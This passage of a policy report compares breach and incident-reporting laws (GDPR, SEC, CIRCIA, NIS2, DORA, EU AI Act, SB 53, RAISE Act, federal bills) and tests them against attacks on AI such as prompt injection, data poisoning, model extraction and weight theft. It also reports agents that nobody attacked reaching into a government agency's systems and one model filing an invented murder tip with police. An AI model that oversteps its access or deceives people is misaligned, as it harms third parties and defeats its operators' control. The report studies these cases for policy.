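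SEC filings are public immediately, so the rule offers no confidentiality. The ransomware group ALPHV tried to exploit this in November 2023, about a month before the rule took effect, by complaining to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the group's attack.

| Regime | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Confidentiality and safe harbour | Penalty | What comes back |
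|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws | Unauthorised access to listed personal data | Varies; in Florida, 30 days from determination or reason to believe | Affected people, often the state attorney general | Generally none | Varies; up to $500,000 in Florida | Nothing |
| GDPR | Personal-data breach, unless risk is unlikely | 72 hours from awareness | Data protection authority; affected people if risk is high | Official secrecy; coming forward counts when setting a fine | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover | No reply required |
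| SEC rule | Incident material to investors | 4 business days from the finding of materiality | The public | Public; limited protection from lawsuits over a late filing | SEC enforcement | Nothing |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Substantial incident; any ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours from payment | CISA | Exempt from public-records laws; strict limits on use in court and by regulators | Subpoena, then court action | Anonymised warnings |
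| NIS2 | Actual or possible severe disruption, loss or damage | 24 and 72 hours from awareness; final report a month after notification | National response team or authority | Confidential handling; notifying adds no liability | For the most critical organisations, a maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover | Feedback, if possible within 24 hours |
| DORA | Major incident at a financial firm | 4 hours from classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness | Financial supervisor | Official secrecy | Set by each country | Acknowledgement, sometimes guidance |
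| ASRS | Any aviation safety concern | None; 10 days to qualify for immunity | NASA | Names removed; many penalties waived | None | Alerts, newsletter, public database |
| Coordinated disclosure | Software vulnerability | Agreed or set by the finder, often 90 days | Software maker or coordinator | Private until publication; some makers promise not to sue | Publication without a fix | A repair and a CVE identifier |

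### Where the unfinished rules stand

CIRCIA's reporting duties do not apply until CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finalising it. According to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, it also missed its own target of September 2026 and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The proposal would have covered about 316,000 organisations. Many commenters asked for closer alignment with other federal rules and a narrower scope, so the final rule may cover fewer.

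Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the review was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, though anyone may do so voluntarily. The National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027 (*CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*). At the start of December 2026, private companies had therefore made no compulsory reports under CIRCIA, the regime with the strongest safe harbour.

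The EU is trying to simplify its overlapping incident-reporting duties. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus*, 2025) would have created one reporting point for the whole Union. The member states' governments agreed their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They prefer a single entry point in each country, with an EU-level service that only provides information, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. A company attacked in five countries might still have to work out which national portals to use.

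The governments' text would also require GDPR notifications only when a breach is likely to create a high risk and extend the deadline to 96 hours, as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains. None of these changes is law, so the 72-hour rule remains in force. In late November, the European Parliament had still not adopted the position needed for negotiations to proceed, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

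### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has aviation expertise but cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and has run the system ever since.

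Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA an account of what happened, with their name and telephone number on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the sender for more detail. They return the strip to the sender as proof of the report, and remove identifying information before the account enters a public database. They report urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can correct them, and publish lessons in a monthly newsletter. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year.

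The FAA gives limited immunity to people who file reports. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it, and the pilot had no FAA violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

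A pilot who has strayed into the wrong airspace therefore has a good reason to file a report the same week, but only if they notice the error. NASA warns that its report counts cannot measure how often a hazard occurs. A rise in reports may mean more near misses or more trust in the system. It is also hard to estimate how many accidents ASRS has prevented, because air travel became safer for many other reasons over the same decades.

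Separating the body that receives reports from the regulator would suit AI well. An engineer who gave an assistant too much access to customers' mailboxes may fear repercussions as much as a pilot does. But the immunity works because one agency controls every pilot's licence and can promise not to act against it. Engineers who deploy AI need no licence. A regulator could waive a fine for their company, but could not stop the company from dismissing them.

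Anonymity is also easier to protect in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports. A detailed account of an attack on an unusual AI product may identify the only company that sells it. NASA can also publish a report about a confusing approach chart in its database without helping an attacker. A similar service for AI would have to keep some details out of its public reports, because attackers might read them to learn which methods worked.

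### Coordinated disclosure and CVE identifiers

Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually reports it privately to the maker and agrees on a date for publication. If several companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all. The maker prepares a fix, customers install it, and the finder publishes the details. If the maker does nothing, the finder may publish anyway. The CERT center usually gives the maker 45 days, while Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, gives 90.

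The deadline puts pressure on companies that no regulator supervises. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from the CERT center and a public database to compare how quickly software makers fixed flaws before and after disclosure. At any given moment, a maker was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix once the flaw was public. Project Zero reports that makers fixed 93 per cent of the 376 flaws it sent them under its deadline between 2019 and 2021. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018, though other improvements in software development may explain part of that drop.

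Publication also helps attackers. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used attack data from decoy computers connected to the internet. When a software maker released a patch for a previously undisclosed flaw, attacks on that flaw jumped and then gradually declined. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and customers who have not yet installed it are exposed.

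The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each published flaw an identifier, such as the one in the title of the Microsoft notice about Copilot. It began in 1999, when security tools used different names for the same flaw and their users could not tell whether two warnings were about the same problem. Security teams use the identifier to match a warning to the software they run, and companies can use it to refer to the same flaw in their incident reports. It does not show whether anyone has exploited the flaw.

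A shared identifier is useful only if someone maintains the information behind it. In February 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sharply cut back on adding severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries. The security firm VulnCheck counted 12,720 new entries over about the next three months, 11,885 of which the institute had not analysed. In April 2025 the non-profit MITRE, which runs the CVE programme for the US government, warned that its contract was about to expire, and CISA extended it at the last moment. An AI reporting system that depended on a single public budget could have the same problem.

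CVE works well for some AI flaws. EchoLeak, a defect in a particular product that Microsoft could repair, received a CVE identifier. Jailbreaks are harder to count. Under the CVE rules, two flaws generally get separate identifiers if the maker can fix them independently. If one jailbreak works on twelve companies' models because they were trained in similar ways, it might count as one weakness or twelve. If a small change in wording defeats a new filter, that could count as a new flaw or as a failed repair of the old one.

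### Identity theft after breach laws

The best evidence that compulsory reporting reduces harm comes from the US states, because they adopted data breach disclosure laws in different years. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission in states with and without a law between 2002 and 2009, adjusting for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes over time. The laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent. Breaches caused at most about 35 per cent of known identity thefts, so the effect on all identity theft would be around 2 per cent.

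The true effect could be larger, because notifications can raise the number of recorded thefts without any increase in crime. A person who receives one may check a bank statement, discover a theft and complain. A new duty to report attacks on AI would affect incident counts in the same way, so they would probably rise in the first years even if attacks became rarer.

Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, examined the provisions of state laws separately, comparing each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states that had not yet adopted it. Requiring companies to notify consumers had little effect on identity-theft reports on its own, but requiring them to notify a state regulator as well reduced those reports by about 10 per cent. Laws that made companies disclose even low-risk breaches appeared to increase identity-theft reports by about 4 per cent,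 perhaps because people who receive many unimportant warnings stop reading them.

Both studies infer an effect from states that chose their own laws, and a state that adopts a strict provision may also take other measures against fraud. Kesari's result still gives some support to requiring public notice of fewer incidents, combined with reporting to a competent official body. It supports the EU governments' plan less clearly, because that plan would raise the threshold for telling the regulator.

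Individuals can also do little with a vague warning. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 2,038 American adults for the research institute RAND. About a quarter recalled receiving a breach notification in the previous year, and 62 per cent of the recipients accepted an offer of free credit monitoring. People can cancel a card if they are told its number leaked. To be similarly useful, a warning about a manipulated chatbot answer would need to identify the answer.

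### Late reports and unnecessary ones

A reporting deadline affects only the time after a company discovers a breach. The security firm Redscan obtained records of 182 breaches that companies had reported to the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in the year before the GDPR took effect. On average, the companies took 60 days to notice the breach and another 21 to report it, and fewer than a quarter would have met a 72-hour deadline. If all of them had reported three days after discovery, the average time from breach to report would have fallen by 18 days, from 81 to 63, whereas earlier detection could have cut it by up to 60 days.

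Regulators have fined some companies for reporting breaches late under the GDPR. The Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for notifying it 22 days late that criminals had obtained 4,109 customers' data. The Irish authority fined Twitter €450,000 in a case that depended on when the company became aware of a breach. Twitter's Irish company was legally responsible for European users' data. Its American parent was investigating a software bug on its behalf but failed to involve the data protection officer promptly. The authority ruled that the Irish company should have known of the breach by 3 January 2019, five days before it notified the authority. A deployer that relies on a model provider's logs could also be found to have reported late if the provider's staff are slow to pass on a suspicion.

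Fear of being late also leads to unnecessary reports. In September 2018, four months after the GDPR took effect, the ICO was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach line. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to an officer that the breach did not need reporting. The ICO received about 14,000 breach reports in the first eleven months of the GDPR, compared with 3,300 in the year before.

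The office had closed more than 12,000 of these reports by May 2019. Only about 17.5 per cent, or roughly 2,100, required the organisation to take any action, and fewer than 0.5 per cent, perhaps 60, led to a fine or an improvement plan. These figures suggest that an honest report rarely leads to punishment, which may give companies some comfort. They also mean that the regulator does most of its work on cases that require nothing further.

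American companies reacted similarly to the SEC's rule. Several of the earliest filings under its new heading for material incidents described attacks that the companies had not found to be material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that oversees company filings, encouraged companies to report such attacks under a different heading so that investors would not overestimate them. The SEC has also punished companies for describing attacks misleadingly. In October 2024 it announced penalties totalling about $7 million against four companies that had played down the effects of the SolarWinds hack, though in disclosures made before the rule.

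### Share prices and concealed attacks

Share prices react differently to different kinds of attack, although companies often assume that disclosure will hurt theirs. Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003), in *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches*, compared share prices around 43 news reports of breaches with the movement of the wider market. They found that prices fell significantly when intruders had reached confidential data, but not after other breaches. Investors might therefore worry less about the extraction of a model than about a leak of its users' conversations, unless they consider the model the company's main secret.

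Andy Lunsford, who runs the security firm BreachRx, told Cybersecurity Dive that hiding a material incident brings only short-term relief and exposes executives to far greater liability later. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) appears to support this. Companies whose concealed attacks came to light lost about 3.6 per cent of their share value in the month of discovery, compared with about 0.7 per cent for those that disclosed an attack themselves.

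Amir and colleagues conclude that managers withhold the more severe attacks, which would have caused larger losses anyway, so the gap does not show that concealment itself cost these companies 2.9 per cent. They also estimate that managers tend to disclose when investors already see about a 40 per cent chance of an attack. The study can include only concealed attacks that were eventually exposed, but a manager deciding whether to stay silent will also consider the ones that never were. The study predates the SEC's 2023 rule, so it cannot show whether a fixed deadline has changed this behaviour.

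Customers may be more forgiving than companies expect. In the RAND survey, only 11 per cent of people who had received a notification stopped doing business with the company. If that held for attacks on AI, the reputational damage assumed in the previous section's example might be too high for many companies. But people may find it harder to forgive an AI assistant that gave them false information about their bank account than a shop that leaked their address.

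### A moment, a count and a repair

The deadlines in these laws work only if an organisation can say when it became aware of an incident. That is often possible after an injection like the one against Cline, which ended in an unauthorised release. It is much harder with an extraction campaign spread across many accounts. The detector from the earlier example raises an alarm in 1 per cent of ordinary weeks and 20 per cent of weeks with a campaign. If the provider initially puts the probability of a campaign at 1 per cent, one alarm raises it to about 17 per cent. Four quiet weeks then reduce it to 8 per cent, and a second alarm raises it to 63 per cent. At that point, reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether the provider "reasonably believes" that an attack has occurred. A third alarm would settle the matter, but by then the attacker would have collected several more weeks of answers.

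A rule could avoid this dispute by counting the reporting deadline from a dated event, as CIRCIA does with ransom payments. For AI, that could be the day a provider closes a group of accounts for suspected extraction, or the day a deployer switches off a feature because of an injection. A company might then delay closing the accounts to delay the report, so the rule would also need a condition based on what the company knew.

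Breach reports also depend on counting. A GDPR breach report should include the approximate number of people and records affected, DORA uses the number of clients affected, and regulators use such numbers to decide which reports to read first. A company can count the rows in a stolen customer database, but if someone poisons a chatbot's sources, the deployer may only be able to estimate the number of corrupted answers from a sample. If it finds 3 corrupted answers in a random sample of 30,000 out of 2 million, the best estimate is 200, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 580. The deployer still would not know how many users acted on those answers. An extraction campaign can involve millions of exchanges without exposing any customer records, so a reporting trigger based on records would miss it.

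The staged reports in the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA work fairly well when the extent of an attack is unclear at first. A deployer could report suspected tampering within one to three days, then send a range for the number of corrupted answers, and correct it a month later. Requiring one exact figure at the start would encourage guesses or delay.

Coordinated disclosure is designed for flaws that can be fixed. When a model runs on a provider's servers, the provider can fix a flaw for everyone at once, which mostly eliminates the weeks when attackers know about a fix that customers haven't installed. But no fix fully removes some weaknesses, such as prompt injection in general. For these, a 90-day deadline would end with the publication of a method that still works, so the deadline would have to apply to reducing the damage instead.

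## Legal duties that now cover attacks on AI systems

Several new laws require AI companies to report incidents, but their drafters mostly had in mind models that escape control or help cause a disaster. Many attacks on AI systems therefore fall under older laws on data breaches and financial risk, or under no law. The table lists the AI-specific rules and the two main federal bills in the United States.

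| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market | Authority in the country of the incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Little effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply |
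| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days | Bill |
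| FRONTIER Act | Developers of frontier models | Commerce Department | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | Bill |

### The European Union

Article 55, as Bieringer and colleagues quote it, requires providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

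The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". The code is voluntary, but providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. The five-day category includes theft of a model's weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. A provider that has not signed could argue that theft alone is not a serious incident, because the Act's definition requires one of the listed harms.

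Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that assess loan applications or screen job candidates. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone the main high-risk rules until December 2027 for uses like these and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company probably has nothing to report under Article 73 until the law treats its system as high-risk.

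### California and New York

California's law is available in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial copy. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have begun to. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
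- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, that materially increases catastrophic risk

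The definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final version of the RAISE Act, are almost identical. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, neither law requires a report. The 24-hour rule doesn't require one either, even if the thieves are about to use the model to hurt people. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a theft becomes a critical safety incident only after it has injured someone.

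Legislators in both states had considered broader rules. An earlier New York State Senate text covered the theft of model weights whenever the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

SB 53 became law in September 2025, and most California bills take effect on the following 1 January, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, checked on 24 October, still lists 1 January 2027 as the starting date.

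New York's deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, while California's runs from discovery. A developer can therefore miss New York's deadline before it is certain that an incident occurred. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but that provision doesn't fine them if they fail to. According to CNA, California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

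Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests, but neither promises that officials won't use a report against the company that sent it. New York's new office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, who enforces the law. Members of the public can also report incidents to both states, so a deployer or an outside researcher could file a report, though officials may choose not to review it.

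### Two bills in Congress

No federal law required AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour or attacks when CNA surveyed the rules in mid-September 2026. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create such a duty. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June.

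A developer would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable incident has happened. These incidents include theft of model weights, unauthorised access to them, and any attempted theft with a credible chance of success. The bill also covers a model's attempts to evade oversight or get around safeguards, and certain dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons.

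Near misses count too, but only if luck prevented the harm. For example, a developer would have to report intruders who could have used its model for a major cyberattack but gave up for their own reasons. If the developer's safeguards had stopped them, the near-miss clause would not apply. This keeps routine defensive successes out of the reports, including some that other companies might have learned from.

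In return, the bill offers a broad safe harbour. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate or punish that developer, except to enforce the reporting duty. People harmed by the incident could still sue using evidence obtained independently. A developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day.

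The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, uses the states' four categories but drops the injury condition for stolen weights and loss of control. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would have to be reported within 72 hours, even if the intruder took nothing. An earlier federal proposal allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. The penalty would be up to $1 million a day. Moran's bill would keep reports out of court, but the reporting provisions of the *FRONTIER Act* contain no such protection.

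### The White House statement of October 2026

In September 2026 the Trump administration was working on an unpublished framework for overseeing the most powerful models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it included no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that advanced models cause before their release. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a one-page set of voluntary standards at the White House. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Trump called these "morally binding". The article mentions commitments to audits and regular meetings, but no commitment to report incidents.

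On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) On 10 October the task force told AI companies to report incidents immediately. Its statement called reporting and repair a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report. The Polish broadcaster RMF24, in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, adds that the task force would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs.

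The statement's legal force is doubtful. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, in *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, describes it as the first binding message to the industry, but cites no law that would make it binding. RMF24 found no penalties in it, and UA.News also notes that it gives no way to monitor compliance. A week after the statement, Clayton was still saying that how companies should report had to be worked out. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force had 120 days from its creation, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations, and that it was considering mandatory reporting. This suggests that it had not already created an enforceable duty to report.

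Companies still have reasons to take the statement seriously. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) helps lead the task force, and the FTC can already act against a company that deceives customers by concealing known security weaknesses. But that power depends on consumer protection law, so it would not cover every late report.

### Four attacks under each rule

Suppose a bank with shares listed in New York has customers in Florida and the EU. It runs a chat assistant and a system that decides on loans, both built on a provider's frontier model. The table applies each rule to four attacks in which nobody is physically hurt:

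- A rival copies the provider's model through fraudulent accounts and obtains no personal data.
- A prompt injection makes the bank's assistant send customer records to an outsider.
- Someone poisons the data behind the loan system, which then wrongly refuses applicants.
- Intruders copy the weights from the provider's servers.

A dash means that the rule requires no report.

| Rule | Extraction | Injection that leaks records | Poisoned loan decisions | Theft of weights |
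|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Perhaps, 5 days | Perhaps, 15 days | Perhaps, 15 days | 5 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 (once high-risk rules apply) | — | — | 15 days, if a rights law is broken | — |
| SB 53 | — | — | — | — |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | — | — | — | — |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | — | Perhaps, 7 days | — | 7 days |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | — | Perhaps, 72 hours | — | 72 hours |
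| GDPR | — | 72 hours | Only if personal data was altered | Only if the weights contain personal data |
| US state breach laws | — | 30 days in Florida | — | — |
| SEC rule, listed companies only | Perhaps, if material | 4 business days, if material | 4 business days, if material | 4 business days, if material |
| NIS2 or, for the bank, DORA | Perhaps, 24 hours | 4 hours once classified as major | 4 hours once classified as major | 24 hours, if the provider is covered |
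| CIRCIA (no final rule yet) | — | — | — | — |

CIRCIA's row is empty because its duties have not yet taken effect. The rows for the two state AI laws are empty because none of the attacks injures anyone, involves a catastrophe, or involves a model that deceives its developer. The White House statement is missing from the table because nobody has published a definition of the incidents it covers.

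These duties cover extraction least. The GDPR and the state breach laws apply only when personal data is involved, and Article 73 applies only when a high-risk system causes harm. The FRONTIER Act covers access to weights, but the rival never had that access. Moran's bill defines weights more broadly, to include other "internal artifacts" from which someone could substantially reproduce the model. A provider whose model's hidden reasoning had leaked might try to rely on this wording, but reasoning is text that the model produces, and no one could run a copy from that text alone.

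The uncertain cells for extraction depend on whether collecting answers through fraudulent accounts breaches the provider's security. Google Threat Intelligence Group's view that extraction does not typically threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability suggests there is no breach. The SEC rule also applies only to listed companies, and NIS2 only to covered sectors. No American rule in the table clearly required Anthropic to disclose the 151 million exchanges it attributed to Alibaba, so it probably disclosed them voluntarily.

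Older laws cover the leaked records well, but they require the bank to report the leak, and the bank must first notice it. Article 73 does not apply because an ordinary customer-service assistant is not a high-risk system. The model's provider might have to report the leak under Article 55 as a breach of fundamental rights if the leak was serious and the model caused it, but the provider may never learn what happened inside the bank.

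The federal bills might unintentionally cover the injection. Moran's bill applies when a model attempts to circumvent safeguards or gain unauthorised access, and it does not exempt behaviour caused by an attacker. The FRONTIER Act makes loss of control reportable but does not define the term. If either bill covers the injection, the model's developer would have to report it, and the bank would have only its existing duties.

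Poisoning falls outside the state breach laws because the attacker takes nothing. The GDPR also covers unauthorised changes to personal data, so it applies if the attacker altered applicants' records, but not if they planted false market statistics. Article 73 would require a report if the wrong refusals broke a law, such as one against discrimination, but a poisoned system that was equally unfair to everybody might break no such law. Neither federal bill has a category for a system that simply makes bad decisions. DORA covers poisoning better because it has banks classify incidents by their effects.

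Article 73 does not cover the theft of weights, because the theft does not itself cause harm through a high-risk system. The state breach laws do not cover it either, because weights are not among the kinds of personal data they specify. The GDPR could apply if someone can recover personal data from the weights. The SEC rule covers only listed companies, so in December 2026 an unlisted American provider with no business in Europe could have its weights stolen and lawfully tell no one, unless a contract required disclosure.

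### Agents that nobody attacked

Calls in late 2026 for wider reporting duties came mainly from incidents in which nobody had attacked the AI systems. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, a government agency, and to three other systems. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, drawing on The Guardian, reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but told the government only in mid-September. In another case, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police an invented murder tip, and the company told them more than two months later.

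A reporting deadline would probably have shortened the delay in Australia. Even if OpenAI learned of the access on the last day of August, it took about two weeks to tell the government, longer than New York's 72 hours or the seven days in Moran's bill. The Philadelphia case is less clear. TRT Haber reports that Anthropic concealed the tip for more than two months, while RMF24 reports that the company detected its series of incidents in late September. If RMF24 is right, most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that part.

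The existing rules fit both cases poorly. California's law covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Data breach laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but that organisation may not know that an outside agent has been in its systems. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there were no signs that anyone's personal data had been obtained in the Australian case, so a breach law might not have applied anyway. The invented murder tip wasted the time of whoever handled it but exposed no records.

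On 16 October, three US agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train and test agents. The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, 2026). They advise companies to tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, and then to make any report the law requires. Companies may also share further details with the government. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably.

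An action that results from a prompt injection counts as instructed under this definition, even though the instruction came from an attacker. The distinction is useful to researchers who want to know whether a model misbehaves on its own, but it works less well as a reporting trigger because the same event can be classified either way, depending on its cause. Suppose a company discovers that its agent has submitted 20 false forms to a government website. This is a control incident if the agent acted without instruction, but an attack on the agent if it followed instructions on a web page it had read. The government office needs the warning equally urgently in both cases, but the company may need weeks of replays to find out which it was.

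A reporting trigger based on what the agent did, such as entering an outside system without permission, would avoid this problem. The company could report the act first and explain the cause later. Australia could write such a rule. Its government has accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider mandatory reports of improper model behaviour and of cyber incidents involving autonomous agents. A duty limited to misbehaving agents would still not cover extraction or the theft of weights.

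### Arguments about wider duties

Supporters of wider duties want the government to learn of dangers before they cause harm. In Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI argues that officials need to identify risks early enough to respond before incidents grow. The argument is particularly strong for stolen weights, because a provider cannot recall a copied file the way it can close a fraudulent account. The days after the theft may therefore be the best opportunity to find the thieves, and a law that requires reports only after an injury would miss it.

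The main objection is the burden of reporting. Moran's bill covers any attempt by a deployed model to circumvent safeguards, with no minimum level of harm. If a provider handled 100 million interactions a day and one in a million involved such an attempt, it would have to file 100 reports a day, and officials would have to pick out the serious ones. The bill does direct the Commerce Department to minimise ambiguity and undue burden, so its regulations could set a threshold or allow summaries. Reporting the theft of weights doesn't raise this problem, because such theft should be rare and is easy to describe.

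High penalties could make the burden worse. Under Moran's bill, a company that filed a report 30 days late could face a penalty of up to $60 million. Even if the company saw only a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, its expected penalty would be up to $6 million, compared with $100,000 for a first violation in New York. This gives companies a strong incentive to report, but it would also encourage their lawyers to report every doubtful case, as many companies did when the GDPR took effect.

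Critics also point to duplicate filings. Wiley sees New York's law as another separate state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal one. A provider operating in New York, California and the EU could have to report an injury resulting from stolen weights three times, within 72 hours in New York, five days in the EU and 15 days in California.

Under their current laws, California and New York may each accept a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to their own or stricter, though New York would still want a copy of each report. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would match New York's and be shorter than California's. The seven-day deadline in Moran's bill would be short enough for California but probably not for New York, so passing the bill might add a deadline for providers.

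The remaining worry is that reports reveal weaknesses attackers could use, and each additional office that receives a report could leak it. Moran's bill would require the Commerce Department to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report, within 48 hours in the most urgent cases. The FRONTIER Act would let every state attorney general opt in to receive reports. Moran's bill leaves the department some room to tell Congress that an incident occurred without describing the method of attack, and a first report to the department could also omit the method until a repair is ready. Secrecy is less useful when model weights are stolen, because the thieves already have the file and the details investigators need are about the break-in.

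## Incident databases, report formats and sharing between companies

Most of the reports these laws require go to officials who don't have to publish them. The public record of attacks on AI therefore comes mainly from databases, whose maintainers mostly collect what others have published.

### The public collections

Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections as they stood in July 2026.

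| Collection | Entries | Sources | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Over 16,600 | News, research papers | AI harms of every kind |
| Huntr | Over 2,300 | Registered users | Security flaws |
| AI Risk Database | Over 2,000 | Registered users | AI security flaws |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Over 1,500 | News, research papers | Security and ethical failures |
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,500 | News, research papers | AI harms of every kind |
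| Political Deepfakes Incidents Database | 200 | News | Political deepfakes |
| Language Model Vulnerabilities and Exposures | 136 | News, research papers, registered users | Failures of language models |
| Collection by Grosse and others (2024) | 32 | Anonymous accounts | Incidents that practitioners described |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | News, research papers | Attacks and realistic tests |

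Only the collection by Grosse and others relies on anonymous accounts. The OECD's monitor is more than 500 times as large. Huntr and the AI Risk Database also receive first-hand reports, but these describe weaknesses that a reader can reproduce, many of which attackers may never have used.

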